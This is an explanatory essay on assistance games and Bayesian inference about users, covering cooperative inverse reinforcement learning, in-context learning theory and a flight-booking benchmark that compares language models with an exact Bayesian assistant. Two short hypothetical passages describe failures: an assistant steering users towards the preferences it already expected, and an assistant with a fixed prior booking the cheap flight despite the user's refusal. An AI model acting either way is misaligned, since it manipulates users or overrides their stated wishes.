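# Do language-model assistants behave as Bayesian agents uncertain about what their users want?

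## The assistance-game picture of a helpful machine

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working together towards the person's goal, where only the person knows the goal at the start. The machine has to infer the goal from what the person does and says, while still being useful. Computer scientists developed the model with robots and desktop software in mind. Researchers have since applied it to chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on language models, programs that learn to predict text.

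A good player of the game considers several guesses about what the person wants and adjusts its confidence in each as it gets evidence. It asks a question when the answer is worth the trouble of asking, and it defers to the person while it is unsure. Testing whether language-model assistants do any of this requires an exact statement of what a good player does.

### The game

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues presented an early version of this picture in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014). They started from the Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice in which each action moves the world from one state to another with some probability and earns some reward. They added a user to this model, with a hidden goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the user does, but never the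 goal. In one test, the assistant guessed which folder a computer user wanted and offered shortcuts to it.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the assistance game the form that most later work uses. Inverse reinforcement learning means watching someone act and working out which reward function (a scoring of outcomes) would explain the behaviour. This method has two faults as a way to build a helpful machine. A robot that watches a person make coffee every morning and adopts the inferred reward as its own will try to get coffee for itself, when it should help the person get coffee. The method also assumes that the person acts as if the robot were not there, so it doesn't allow for the person explaining what they want or the robot asking.

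Their game removes both faults. It has these parts:

- a set of states S, the situations the world can be in;
- two sets of actions, A^H for the human and A^R for the robot;
- a rule T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R), which gives the probability of each next state;
- a set Θ of possible hidden preferences, and a reward R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) that depends on which θ in Θ is the true one;
- a starting distribution P₀(s₀, θ), which includes the prior, the probability of each θ before any evidence;
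- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The game begins with a random draw of the first state and θ. Only the human sees θ, but both the human and the robot know the distribution it came from. At every step, both act, observe each other's action, and receive the same reward. The robot's choices may depend on all the states and actions so far, but not on the rewards, which would reveal θ. The best pair of strategies is the one with the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

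Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper, later described the design with three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. In the game, these correspond to the shared reward, the prior over θ, and the human actions that the robot observes.

Because the human and the robot share a reward, both benefit when the human teaches and the robot learns, so no extra rule is needed to make them do so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. The human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose that the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely and that the true value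 is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot takes the even split as a sign of near-indifference and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human therefore does better overall by giving up 0.02 in the first step to inform the robot.

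### From a game to a planning problem

Finding the best pair of strategies is hard because each player's best move depends on how the other will interpret it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simplified the problem by noting that θ is the only thing one player knows and the other does not. The two players can therefore be replaced by a single coordinator who sees only what both of them see, chooses the robot's action, and gives the human a rule for what to do under each possible preference. This one-player problem has an optimal solution in which behaviour depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, so the robot can discard the rest of the history once it has updated its belief.

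With five human actions and ten possible preferences, the coordinator still has 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, rules to choose from at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cuts the computation by an exponential factor without losing the optimal solution. In the larger games this made solvable, the human taught the robot, and the robot interpreted the human's actions as teaching.

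Fixing the human's strategy in advance simplifies the problem further. If the assistant has a description π_H(a^H | s, θ) of how probable each human action is in each state under each preference, it can treat the human as part of the environment instead of a second player. The full state becomes the pair (s, θ), of which the assistant sees only s. The human's reactions become part of the rule for how the world changes, and each human action becomes an observation that carries information about θ. The result is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of planning when part of the state is hidden, with the assistant as the only decision-maker.

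Fern and colleagues built their model this way from the start, as a collection of ordinary decision problems, one for each goal, that all have the same visible states. The assistant faces one of these problems but cannot see which. As a simplification, the human follows a fixed strategy and does not adapt to the assistant, so the model leaves out the human's incentive to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify this as the key difference between their own model and this one.

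In the planning problem the assistant's belief changes by Bayes' rule. If b(θ) is the probability of θ before the human acts, the probability afterwards is

b′(θ) = π_H(a^H | s, θ) · b(θ) ÷ (the sum of the same product over every θ).

The new distribution is the posterior. The description π_H is the user model, or likelihood. The assistant needs a user model before the interaction, because an action is evidence about θ only if it is more probable under some preferences than under others. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) identifies this as a distinctive feature of assistance games, where what the robot learns from an action depends on the human's entire policy, including what the human would have done with a different goal.

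### Two kinds of traveller

For example, an assistant books flights for a traveller who is either price-minded or time-minded, and it gives each possibility a prior of 0.5. It assumes that a price-minded traveller picks the cheap flight over the fast one with probability 0.8, and a time-minded traveller with probability 0.3. Neither probability is 0 or 1 because people are not perfectly consistent.

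The traveller picks a cheap flight. Multiplying each hypothesis's prior by the likelihood of that choice gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for "price-minded" and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for "time-minded". Dividing 0.40 by their sum, 0.55, gives a posterior of about 0.73 for "price-minded". This becomes the prior for the next observation, and a second cheap flight raises it to about 0.88. Each cheap flight multiplies the odds of "price-minded" by 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.7. A fast flight multiplies them by 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.29, so choosing one on the third trip would lower the probability to 0.67.

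All of this depends on the user model. Suppose the assistant assumed that time-minded travellers take the cheap flight 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because it is nearly as quick on many routes. The first cheap choice would move the belief only to 0.57. Two assistants with the same prior can see the same choice, apply Bayes' rule correctly and still reach different beliefs if their user models differ.

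To choose a flight, the assistant needs utilities as well as a belief about θ. Utilities are numbers for how good each outcome is under each θ. The assistant averages each option's utilities, weighted by the posterior, to get its expected utility, and picks the option with the highest. Say a price-minded traveller values the cheap flight at 10 and the fast one at 4, and a time-minded traveller values them at 2 and 10. In the last two columns below, the time-minded traveller will miss an important meeting on the cheap flight, so its utility for that traveller is −20 instead of 2.

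| Evidence so far | Belief in "price-minded" | Expected utility: cheap | Expected utility: fast | Cheap, with a meeting at stake | Best booking with a meeting at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 6.0 | 7.0 | −5.0 | fast |
| one cheap choice | 0.73 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 1.8 | fast |
| two cheap choices | 0.88 | 9.0 | 4.7 | 6.3 | cheap |

Without the meeting, seeing the traveller choose a cheap option once is enough for the assistant to switch its booking from the fast flight to the cheap one. With the meeting, the assistant should still book the fast flight after seeing that choice, even though it thinks the traveller is probably price-minded. An observer who saw only the booking might conclude that the assistant had learned nothing. The assistant could also ask the traveller before booking, which is worthwhile when the expected improvement in the booking (the value of information)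 outweighs the burden of asking.

Realistic versions differ mainly in size. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) built a flight-booking assistant in which θ is a list of eight weights on features such as carrier and price. Each weight takes one of five values in their data, so θ has 390,625 possible values. In its general form, their user model is noisily rational, meaning that the probability that a user refers to a flight grows with the exponential of its reward. Better flights are more likely to be chosen, but never certain to be. In their implementation they turned the noise off, because users nearly always asked for the best flight. They also treat the wording of a request as evidence. If someone asks for "the JetBlue flight" when "the expensive flight" would have identified the same one, the assistant can infer that the airline matters, but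 not whether price does. Their model was 12 per cent more accurate, in relative terms, than models that treated the words only as a way of identifying a flight.

Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best assistant strategy is PSPACE-complete, which means that computer scientists believe no efficient method can solve the problem in general. Their proof uses contrived cases in which the user's actions reveal practically nothing until it is too late to help, so good approximations may still be possible in ordinary cases. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated version in which the preference can change from round to round and both sides learn as they go. It gives the first efficient learning methods with a performance guarantee. Over many rounds, the reward that human and assistant earn together approaches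 at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. So no practical assistant, artificial or human, plays every assistance game perfectly, and it is fairer to compare assistants with good approximate play.

### Learning first, or learning while helping

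A machine can be uncertain about what its user wants and still not fit the assistance-game picture. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, Shah and colleagues (2020) distinguish assistance from reward learning. A reward-learning system has two separate modules. The first interacts with the person to estimate the reward function, and the second acts to maximise that estimate. The estimate may be a whole probability distribution, so the system need not be overconfident, but the second module does not plan for any further learning. In an assistance game, one decision-maker does both jobs, so it can plan to learn about θ.

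Rohin Shah, the first author, explained the difference on the reinforcement learning podcast TalkRL using the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice. Alice is at the office and can't be reached, and the robot does not know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three. An assistant in an assistance game can plan to make the crust now, ask Alice when she comes home, and then add the filling. A reward learner cannot form this plan because its acting module does not have asking Alice as an available action.

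Shah gave two further advantages. First, an assistant can ask only questions whose answers will affect what it does. A household robot whose only task is to estimate θ has reason to ask when you like to eat dinner, but also what colour you would paint your house and where you would hide if Martians landed, since all of these are facts about your preferences. A robot that also plans its actions can skip the question about Martians because the answer is unlikely to matter. Second, an assistant can learn from ordinary behaviour and act on what it learns immediately. When it sees someone collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl, whereas a reward learner would watch the whole pie being made and help with the next one.

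Alternating between the two modules, with ten steps of learning and then ten of acting, does not recover these advantages, because neither module accounts for what the other will do. Reward learning is the special case of the assistance game in which all communication must come before any action. Shah acknowledged that he and his co-authors wrote down the mathematics and asked whether the optimal agent would behave as people want, but did not try to show how to build one.

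### How language-model assistants are made

Chat assistants are not usually trained in assistance games. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for training them that way, describes the standard pipeline as three stages. In pretraining, a neural network processes an enormous quantity of text, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to make each word that actually came next more probable. Supervised fine-tuning, often called instruction tuning, then applies much the same procedure to examples of requests and good responses. Finally, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare responses, developers fit a reward function to those judgements, and further training shifts the model towards responses that score well.

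None of these stages includes an explicit θ, prior or posterior. The reward function in the third stage resembles R in the game, but in its basic form it takes a conversation and a response and returns a score, with no separate input for the preferences of the particular person in the conversation. Suppose half of the raters are price-minded travellers and half are time-minded, and all of them rate bookings made in reply to a bare request for a flight. With the utilities above and no meeting at stake, the fast flight averages 7 and the cheap one 6, so training favours the fast flight for everyone who opens with that request. A Bayesian assistant with an even prior would make the same booking if it had to book at once, but the two assistants would differ if they could ask first.

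Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF discourages clarifying questions. When training rewards each response by how well people rate it, a question earns little because its benefit comes a turn later. For the same reason, the model has little incentive to hedge or stay uncertain about the user's goal. Raters can also mistake an unhelpful response for a helpful one, whereas the reward in an assistance game depends on the true θ, not the human's approval. Laidlaw and colleagues are arguing for a rival method, and their point about questions holds only for training that scores one response at a time. Developers can score whole conversations instead. Still, the argument gives a definite reason to expect standard assistants to ask too few questions.

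They may still hold beliefs about their users. On TalkRL, Shah distinguished how developers train a system from what the trained system does, and he noted that learning from human feedback could produce a system that acts like a reward learner or one that acts like an assistant in the game's sense. Pretraining is one way to produce the second kind. For example, a program might be trained only to predict the traveller's next choice. If travellers really are as the user model describes, the best estimate of the probability that the next choice will be cheap is 0.55 before any evidence, 0.66 after one cheap choice and 0.74 after two. A program that learned to produce these numbers from many travellers' records would be using the information in the posterior, even without being told that there are two kinds of traveller. Internet text comes from people with many different aims, so inferences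 of the same kind help a model predict it well.

Predicting a user is still a different task from helping one, and later training may strengthen such inferences, leave them unused or override them. The design of a language-model assistant therefore does not settle whether a system built without θ will learn, choose, ask and defer as a good player of an assistance game would.

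## What it would mean for an assistant to be Bayesian about its user

A system with no explicit θ can still act as if it had one, so anyone who tests an assistant has to settle first what would count as being Bayesian about a user. People use the word for at least four different claims:

- The behavioural claim: the assistant's choices match those of some Bayesian agent.
- The coherence claim: the probabilities it states for θ obey the axioms of probability (for example, the probabilities of all the possible preferences add up to one) and change by Bayes' rule.
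- The encoding claim: the activity inside its network contains a posterior over θ, which a researcher could read out.
- The causal claim: the network computes the assistant's actions from that posterior, so altering the posterior would alter the actions to match.

Each claim implies more about the inside of the system than the one before it, but an assistant can satisfy a stronger claim and still fail a weaker one. For example, it might correctly state a probability of 0.73 that a traveller is price-minded, then book as if it had learned nothing about the traveller.

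### Why matching choices proves little

An assistant that books the cheapest flight for everyone, whatever they say or do, satisfies the behavioural claim. It makes the same bookings as a Bayesian agent whose prior gives probability 1 to "wants the cheapest flight" and 0 to every other taste. Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero, so even if a user chooses a hundred expensive flights in a row, the agent can apply the rule correctly each time without changing its belief.

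Abraham Wald's complete class theorem explains why matches of this kind are easy to find. A decision rule assigns an action to every possible observation. One rule dominates another if it does at least as well under every θ and better under at least one. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. Wald proved that, under certain conditions, every admissible rule is optimal for some prior.

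The two kinds of traveller from the earlier example illustrate this. The assistant sees a traveller choose once between a cheap and a fast flight, then books a flight for them when no meeting is at stake. If it doesn't randomise, it can follow one of four rules.

| Booking rule | Average utility if price-minded | Average utility if time-minded | Priors on "price-minded" that make the rule optimal |
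|---|---|---|---|
| always cheap | 10.0 | 2.0 | 0.82 and above |
| copy the traveller's choice | 8.8 | 7.6 | 0.33 to 0.82 |
| always fast | 4.0 | 10.0 | 0.33 and below |
| do the opposite of the traveller's choice | 5.2 | 4.4 | none |

Copying the traveller dominates doing the opposite. Copying and the two rules that ignore the evidence are each optimal for some prior. With a prior of 0.85, the assistant should ignore a single fast choice but not two in a row. Only a prior of 1 justifies ignoring fast choices however many the traveller makes.

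*Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) gives the geometric idea behind the theorem. Each rule is a point whose coordinates are its utility for price-minded travellers and its utility for time-minded travellers. Choosing between rules at random fills in the area between the points. An admissible rule lies on the upper-right edge of this area, so a straight line can pass through it with no rule beyond the line. The slope of the line determines how much weight each kind of traveller gets, and those weights, scaled to add up to one, are the prior.

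With finitely many preferences, observations and flights, the theorem needs no further conditions. With infinitely many preferences, the usual versions assume that the set of preferences is compact (roughly, closed and bounded), that each rule's results vary continuously with θ, and that the set of achievable results includes its boundary. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021) point out in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* that if compactness or continuity fails, some admissible rules are not optimal for any prior. Statisticians have repaired the theorem by also including limits of Bayesian rules. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser instead allow priors that give some values of θ an infinitely small but positive weight.

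Conversely, a rule can be optimal for a prior and still be wasteful. Suppose two flights cost the same and one is much faster. An assistant certain that its user cares only about price expects to lose nothing by booking the slower one. Yet the faster flight would be as good for that user and better for a user who also cares about time. Duanmu and colleagues note two conditions that exclude such cases. A rule is admissible if it is the only optimal rule for its prior or, given enough continuity, if its prior rules out no possible θ.

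The theorem takes the user model and the utilities as given and lets only the prior vary. If the utilities can vary too, any behaviour satisfies the behavioural claim. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observe in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that even an "agent" that does nothing can be described as a utility maximiser.

A test can disprove the claim only if the tester fixes the prior, the user model and the utilities before looking at the assistant's choices. Suppose the assistant sees the user choose a cheap flight once, then books the fast one. With the example's numbers and an even prior, this is a mistake. It would be correct if the prior probability that the user prefers cheap flights were below one third, if both kinds of traveller took the cheap flight equally often, or if the user had an important meeting to get to. A tester who leaves any of the three open can always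 adjust it afterwards to make the booking correct.

Experimenters can fix all three by drawing simulated users from a known distribution and giving the assistant the details. Alternatively, they can ask the assistant for its own prior and user model and check whether its later probabilities follow from them. This method tests only coherence, so an assistant with an absurd prior could pass.

### Inference as a by-product of prediction

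The usual argument that language models should be Bayesian without anyone designing them that way starts from in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt while its parameters stay the same. Given a few sentences that pair famous people with their nationalities, a model continues the pattern for the next name. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, derive this ability from four main premises:

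- Each document in the pretraining text has a hidden concept, drawn from a prior, that shapes the whole document. The concept sets the probabilities of a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes step by step and produces the words.
- The language model has learned the distribution of this text exactly.
- All the examples in the prompt share one concept, which belongs to the family of concepts behind the pretraining text.
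- Each example carries enough information about the concept to outweigh the prompt's unnatural format. Ordinary biographies do not jump from one person's nationality to another person's name.

By the laws of probability, the model's prediction is then

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt) d(concept).

The second factor is a posterior over concepts. As examples accumulate, the weight of each wrong concept shrinks exponentially relative to that of the true one. In the limit, the model's top prediction is the best possible one. If the "concept" is what a user wants and the "prompt" is the conversation so far, the same reasoning gives a posterior over θ that no one explicitly programmed.

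Xie and colleagues tested the theory on about ten million tokens (roughly, words) of artificial text generated from five concepts. Small networks trained on this text became more accurate when prompts contained more or longer examples. This ability to learn from the prompt disappeared when the training text came from a single concept, which supports the claim that the model must have had something to infer during training. It also disappeared when the prompt used concepts outside the original five, which is consistent with Bayes' rule, since the rule cannot give weight to a hypothesis missing from the prior. For an assistant, that would correspond to a user whose wants do not resemble any in the training data.

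In the same experiments, accuracy differed by 10 to 40 per cent between orderings of the same four examples. An exact Bayesian's predictions would also depend somewhat on order, because the training text contains no independent examples, which makes the transitions between examples in the prompt unusual. But a gap this large suggests that the networks only approximate exact Bayesian inference.

Real text is not a mixture of hidden Markov models, and no network fits its training text exactly. The theorem also concerns the limit of infinitely many examples, but a user may give an assistant only two or three clues, and it has to weigh each one correctly. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes the earlier evidence as coming from toy domains and sets out a Bayesian account for large models in practical settings.

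### Inference as the best solution to a training problem

A more general argument comes from meta-learning, in which a system trains on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) considers a predictor with memory. For each training sequence, the procedure draws θ from a prior and uses θ to generate observations. The predictor receives the observations but not θ. Its loss at each step is the log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the next observation.

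The average log-loss is lowest when the predictor's probabilities equal the true frequencies, such as the 0.66 from the earlier example for a second cheap choice after a first. These frequencies are the Bayesian predictions,

π(x_t | x_<t) = Σ_θ P(θ | x_<t) · P(x_t | θ, x_<t),

where x_<t stands for everything observed before step t. The conclusion requires that the network be capable of representing this predictor, that its memory be large enough, that there be enough training sequences, and that training actually find the minimum. Ortega and colleagues call this last assumption very strong. Nothing guarantees good predictions on sequences unlike those in training, including longer ones.

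*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang et al., 2020) tested the argument on 14 small problems with known optimal solutions. Ten required predictions, such as forecasting the tosses of a biased coin. In the other four, the network chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payoffs, so it had to balance trying both against using the better one. After training, the networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from the optimum.

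Mikulik and colleagues also asked whether the networks computed like Bayesian agents. They trained a second network to translate the first one's memory states into the states of the ideal Bayesian agent, then compared the outputs from the original and translated states, which matched closely. The reverse translation was less accurate, probably because the networks kept distinctions that the ideal agent discards. The ideal agent stores heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads as the same state, two heads and one tail, but a trained network may store them differently.

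They also found that, in the slot-machine problems, the memory states of even untrained networks often translated closely into Bayesian states, which complicates the encoding claim. An untrained network can map each history to a distinct state, and a history contains everything needed to calculate the posterior. The second network may therefore have calculated the posterior itself. Evidence that a language model encodes a posterior over θ needs to rule this out, and the causal claim needs evidence that the model uses what it encodes.

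### What later training can change

Pretraining uses log-loss, so the meta-learning argument applies to it most directly. Training on human ratings replaces log-loss with a score. Suppose a model sees a traveller choose a cheap flight once, then has to guess the traveller's next choice, and each correct guess earns a point. Guessing "cheap" every time earns 0.66 points on average, while guessing it 66 per cent of the time earns only 0.55. The reward therefore pushes the model's probability for "cheap" towards 1, and the output no longer reflects how uncertain the next choice is. The network might still track a posterior internally, since it has to guess "fast" instead when the traveller's first choice was fast. Training on ratings could undermine the coherence claim but not the encoding claim. How much this happens in a real assistant depends on what raters reward and how far developers let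 the model drift from its pretrained state.

Imitating good answers creates a different problem. Ortega and colleagues analyse an agent that learns by log-loss to imitate experts who know θ. The agent chooses each action with the posterior probability that an expert would take it. If it believed with probability 0.73 that the traveller was price-minded, it would book the cheap flight 73 per cent of the time, for an expected utility of 7.2, whereas always booking it would give 7.8. The agent would also have no examples of useful questions to imitate, because an expert who knows what the user wants has no reason to ask.

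Training on reward can produce Bayesian action if the reward depends on the actual user's θ and training counts the whole interaction. The best strategy is then to gather information whenever doing so increases the total reward, as the networks did with the slot machines. Ratings of single responses by people other than the user meet neither condition. The result also depends on how training combines rewards. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) reports that changes to the meta-training procedure produced agents sensitive to risk and to ambiguity, meaning that they acted differently in situations they knew little about. A Bayes-optimal agent is neutral towards both, but sensitivity to them could be desirable in an assistant whose errors do serious harm.

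### Whether there is a θ to infer

All of this assumes that the user has a preference for the assistant to discover. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute this on several grounds, one of which is that people's preferences can be incomplete. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may prefer neither option but also not regard them as equally good. A single utility number for each option can't represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. An assistant that assumed such numbers would keep looking for an exchange rate between freedom and security that the person doesn't have.

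They also argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values. A traveller who has never considered what two hours are worth may form a view only when the assistant asks. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) goes further, arguing that interaction with an AI system helps to create the preferences it seems to reveal. If the aim is only to satisfy expressed preferences, a system that respects its users can't be distinguished from one that succeeds by changing what they want. An assistant could become more accurate about θ by steering its users towards the preferences it already expected.

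Finally, people's preferences change. Some changes fit the Bayesian picture, because a person may be learning about a taste they had all along, and the assistant can aim at what they would want if better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution, but it does not cover people who deliberately take up a new way of life, or whose wants adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment, because their later preferences are no better informed than their earlier ones.

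Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves give the best reply to this objection, which is that in narrow settings such as buying groceries or planning travel, people usually can weigh cost against quality or time against comfort, and a single scale of reward represents their preferences well enough. The model can also let θ change over time, or replace the single utility with ranges or several separate scores. These extensions make θ harder to infer, and they do not settle which of a person's changing preferences the assistant should serve. The objection is therefore strong against a Bayesian standard for an assistant that advises someone for years about how to live, but weak against a test with flights and simulated users. The experimenter has fixed those users' preferences, so the complexity of human values can't explain an assistant's failure on the test.

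### What a tester should see

Once the prior, user model and utilities are fixed, the theory predicts several patterns in an assistant's behaviour. A simple program can imitate any one of them, so the evidence is stronger when they appear together and in the predicted amounts. These patterns can help test the behavioural and coherence claims, but testing the encoding and causal claims requires experiments on the network's internals.

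The assistant's results, averaged over users drawn from the prior, should improve with evidence. In the flight example without a meeting, the best booking gives an average utility of 7.0 before any evidence, 8.2 after one observed choice and 8.6 after two. The assistant that always books the cheapest flight stays at 6.0. Individual bookings can still get worse with evidence, because a price-minded traveller sometimes picks a fast flight and misleads the assistant.

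The order of the evidence should not matter if θ is fixed and each choice depends only on θ and the options. Two cheap choices and one fast one give a belief of 0.67 in any order, because Bayes' rule multiplies their likelihoods. If preferences drift, recent choices should count for more, so a test of order effects has to make clear to the assistant that preferences are fixed.

An assistant should update its beliefs more when a choice is more informative. If one flight is both cheaper and faster, almost everyone takes it, so the choice reveals almost nothing about whether the traveller cares more about price or time. A program that only counted cheap bookings would wrongly treat it as evidence that the traveller cares more about price. How much the assistant should learn also depends on how consistently the user chooses. The noisily rational user model, in the Boltzmann form that Zhi-Xuan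 and colleagues describe, represents this consistency with a parameter β. When β is 0, the user chooses at random and the assistant should learn nothing. As β rises, choices become more consistent and carry more information.

The assistant should ask a question when the answer would raise expected utility by more than asking would lower it. Suppose an honest answer would settle which kind of traveller the user is, and the assistant could then make a booking with a utility of 10. The value of the answer is 10 minus the expected utility of the best booking the assistant could make without it.

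| Evidence so far | Value of asking, no meeting | Value of asking, meeting at stake |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| one cheap choice | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| two cheap choices | 1.0 | 3.7 |

If a question causes the user 2 units of trouble, the assistant should ask before an ordinary trip until it has seen the user make two cheap choices. If a meeting is at stake, it should ask in all three cases. The value of asking even rises after the first cheap choice, although the assistant has become more certain about θ, because it would otherwise book the fast flight as a precaution for someone who probably cares more about price. An assistant that asked whenever its uncertainty passed a fixed threshold would get this wrong.

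An assistant that is unsure what the user wants should also defer when the user objects. Suppose a traveller has chosen the cheap option twice but refuses when the assistant proposes the cheap flight. If a price-minded traveller would refuse with probability 0.05 and a time-minded one with probability 0.9, the assistant's belief that the traveller is price-minded falls from 0.88 to 0.28, and it should switch to the fast flight. An assistant with a prior of 1 on "price-minded" would treat the refusal as a mistake and, if it could, book the cheap flight anyway.

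## Learning from what users choose and say

When a user picks one option over others, an assistant can learn something about what they want without asking. To judge how well a language model learns from such choices, a tester needs to know how much a Bayesian agent would learn from them. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) simplified the flight-booking task of Lin and colleagues so that they could calculate this.

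### The flight test

In the simplified task, an assistant helps a simulated user through five rounds. In each round it sees three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and recommends one. The user then says whether the recommendation was right and, if not, which flight they preferred. The instructions state that the user's preferences stay the same and forbid the assistant to say that it needs more information, so the test measures learning without asking questions.

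The hidden preference θ is a list of four weights, one for each feature of a flight. Each weight is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, where −1 means the user strongly prefers low values (a cheap or short flight) and 1 means the user strongly prefers high ones. This gives 5⁴ − 1 = 624 simulated users, excluding the one who is indifferent to every feature. Some of them prefer long, expensive flights. Each feature is a number between 0 and 1. A flight's reward is the sum of its four features, each multiplied by its weight, and the user always chooses the flight with the highest reward.

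The standard of comparison is the Bayesian Assistant, a program that computes the exact posterior. It starts from a uniform prior over 624 possible preferences. Because the simulated users never make mistakes, each choice rules out every preference that would have favoured a different flight. For example, if the three flights differed only in price and the user took the cheapest, the program would rule out the 250 preferences that favour higher prices and keep the other 374. It then averages the remaining preferences and recommends the flight with the highest reward under that average. Since the reward is a weighted sum, this flight also has the highest expected utility.

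After each round, Qiu and colleagues tested the assistant on 100 new sets of three flights. They gave no feedback on these and kept them out of the main conversation, so the assistant could not learn from the test. Random guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time.

| Assistant | Accuracy after one round (%) | Accuracy after five rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Assistant | 58 | 81 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45 | 58 |
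| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 51 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42 | 49 |
| Human participants | 39 | 47 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40 | 42 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37 | 40 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 | 38 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 37 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 37 |

The Bayesian Assistant gains 23 percentage points between the first round and the last. It does not reach 100 per cent because five choices among three flights have only 243 possible outcomes, too few to distinguish all the preferences. The two models at the bottom of the table gain nothing. Llama 3 70B improves the most of the language models, but after five rounds it does only as well as the Bayesian Assistant does after one.

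The human figures come from 720 people who played the assistant, 15 for each of 48 simulated users. Qiu and colleagues scored them on the flights in each round, not on the 100 new sets, so the comparison with the models is rough. People improved modestly, and some of their mistakes were understandable. One simulated user cared mainly about leaving early and not at all about price, but the first two flights this user chose were also the cheapest. In the third round, 60 per cent of participants recommended the cheapest flight again, but the user chose the 6 a.m. flight.

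A model can reason correctly and still score low after one round, because its instructions do not say that all 624 preferences are equally common. If its prior favours cheap, short flights, it will misjudge many of these users at first, but its score should rise with more evidence. A Bayesian agent's score would stay flat only if its prior were almost immovable, or if it assumed that people's choices reveal almost nothing about their preferences. Qiu and colleagues extended the conversation to 30 rounds, which should provide enough evidence to outweigh even a strong prior, and Gemma 2 9B still scored 37 per cent.

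Gemma also failed to respond to how informative the choices were. Qiu and colleagues measured the information gain of a set of flights as

log q(θ* | flights, choice) − log q(θ*),

where θ* is the user's true preference and q is the assistant's probability for it. From 5,000 candidate sets they selected some that would teach the Bayesian Assistant a lot and others that would teach it little. The Bayesian Assistant became almost perfectly accurate when the sets were highly informative, but Gemma's accuracy did not depend on them. In one conversation that Qiu and colleagues plotted round by round, Gemma went on giving high probability to preferences that the user's choices had already ruled out.

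### What did not help, and what remains untested

Qiu and colleagues tried several other remedies on Gemma 2 9B. The most accurate, at 39 per cent, was chain-of-thought prompting, which tells a model to reason step by step before answering. The prompt also told it to estimate a probability for each possible strength of preference and use these estimates to choose a flight. Giving the flights as plain numbers, such as a duration of 0.9 instead of "16 hr 6 min", produced 36 per cent, so trouble reading the descriptions does not explain the result. Showing the model earlier rounds in which every recommendation had been correct also produced 36 per cent. A version of Gemma that had been pretrained but not instruction-tuned scored 36 per cent too, which suggests that instruction tuning had not destroyed an ability the model once had.

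The models did learn a little in another setting, a web-shopping task with real products, where a simulated user might want a machine-washable shirt in a particular size. Between the first and last rounds, Gemma 2 9B rose from 46 to 54 per cent and Llama 3 8B from 50 to 59, while Qwen 2.5 7B barely changed. One possible reason is that words such as "machine washable" recur in the descriptions of the chosen products, so a model can improve by matching words, without working out how the user weighs one numerical feature against another.

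*Agentic-Priors* (2026) reports a similar result. It compares putting a person's past choices in a language model's prompt with giving them to a Bayesian learner whose prior is built from the model's estimates. On four datasets (Swissmetro, Cars, Cars CN and Beer), the prompted model fell behind the Bayesian learner by up to 17 percentage points. On the others, it started lower but improved about as fast. Language models can therefore learn from choices in a prompt, but how well they do so varies greatly from task to task.

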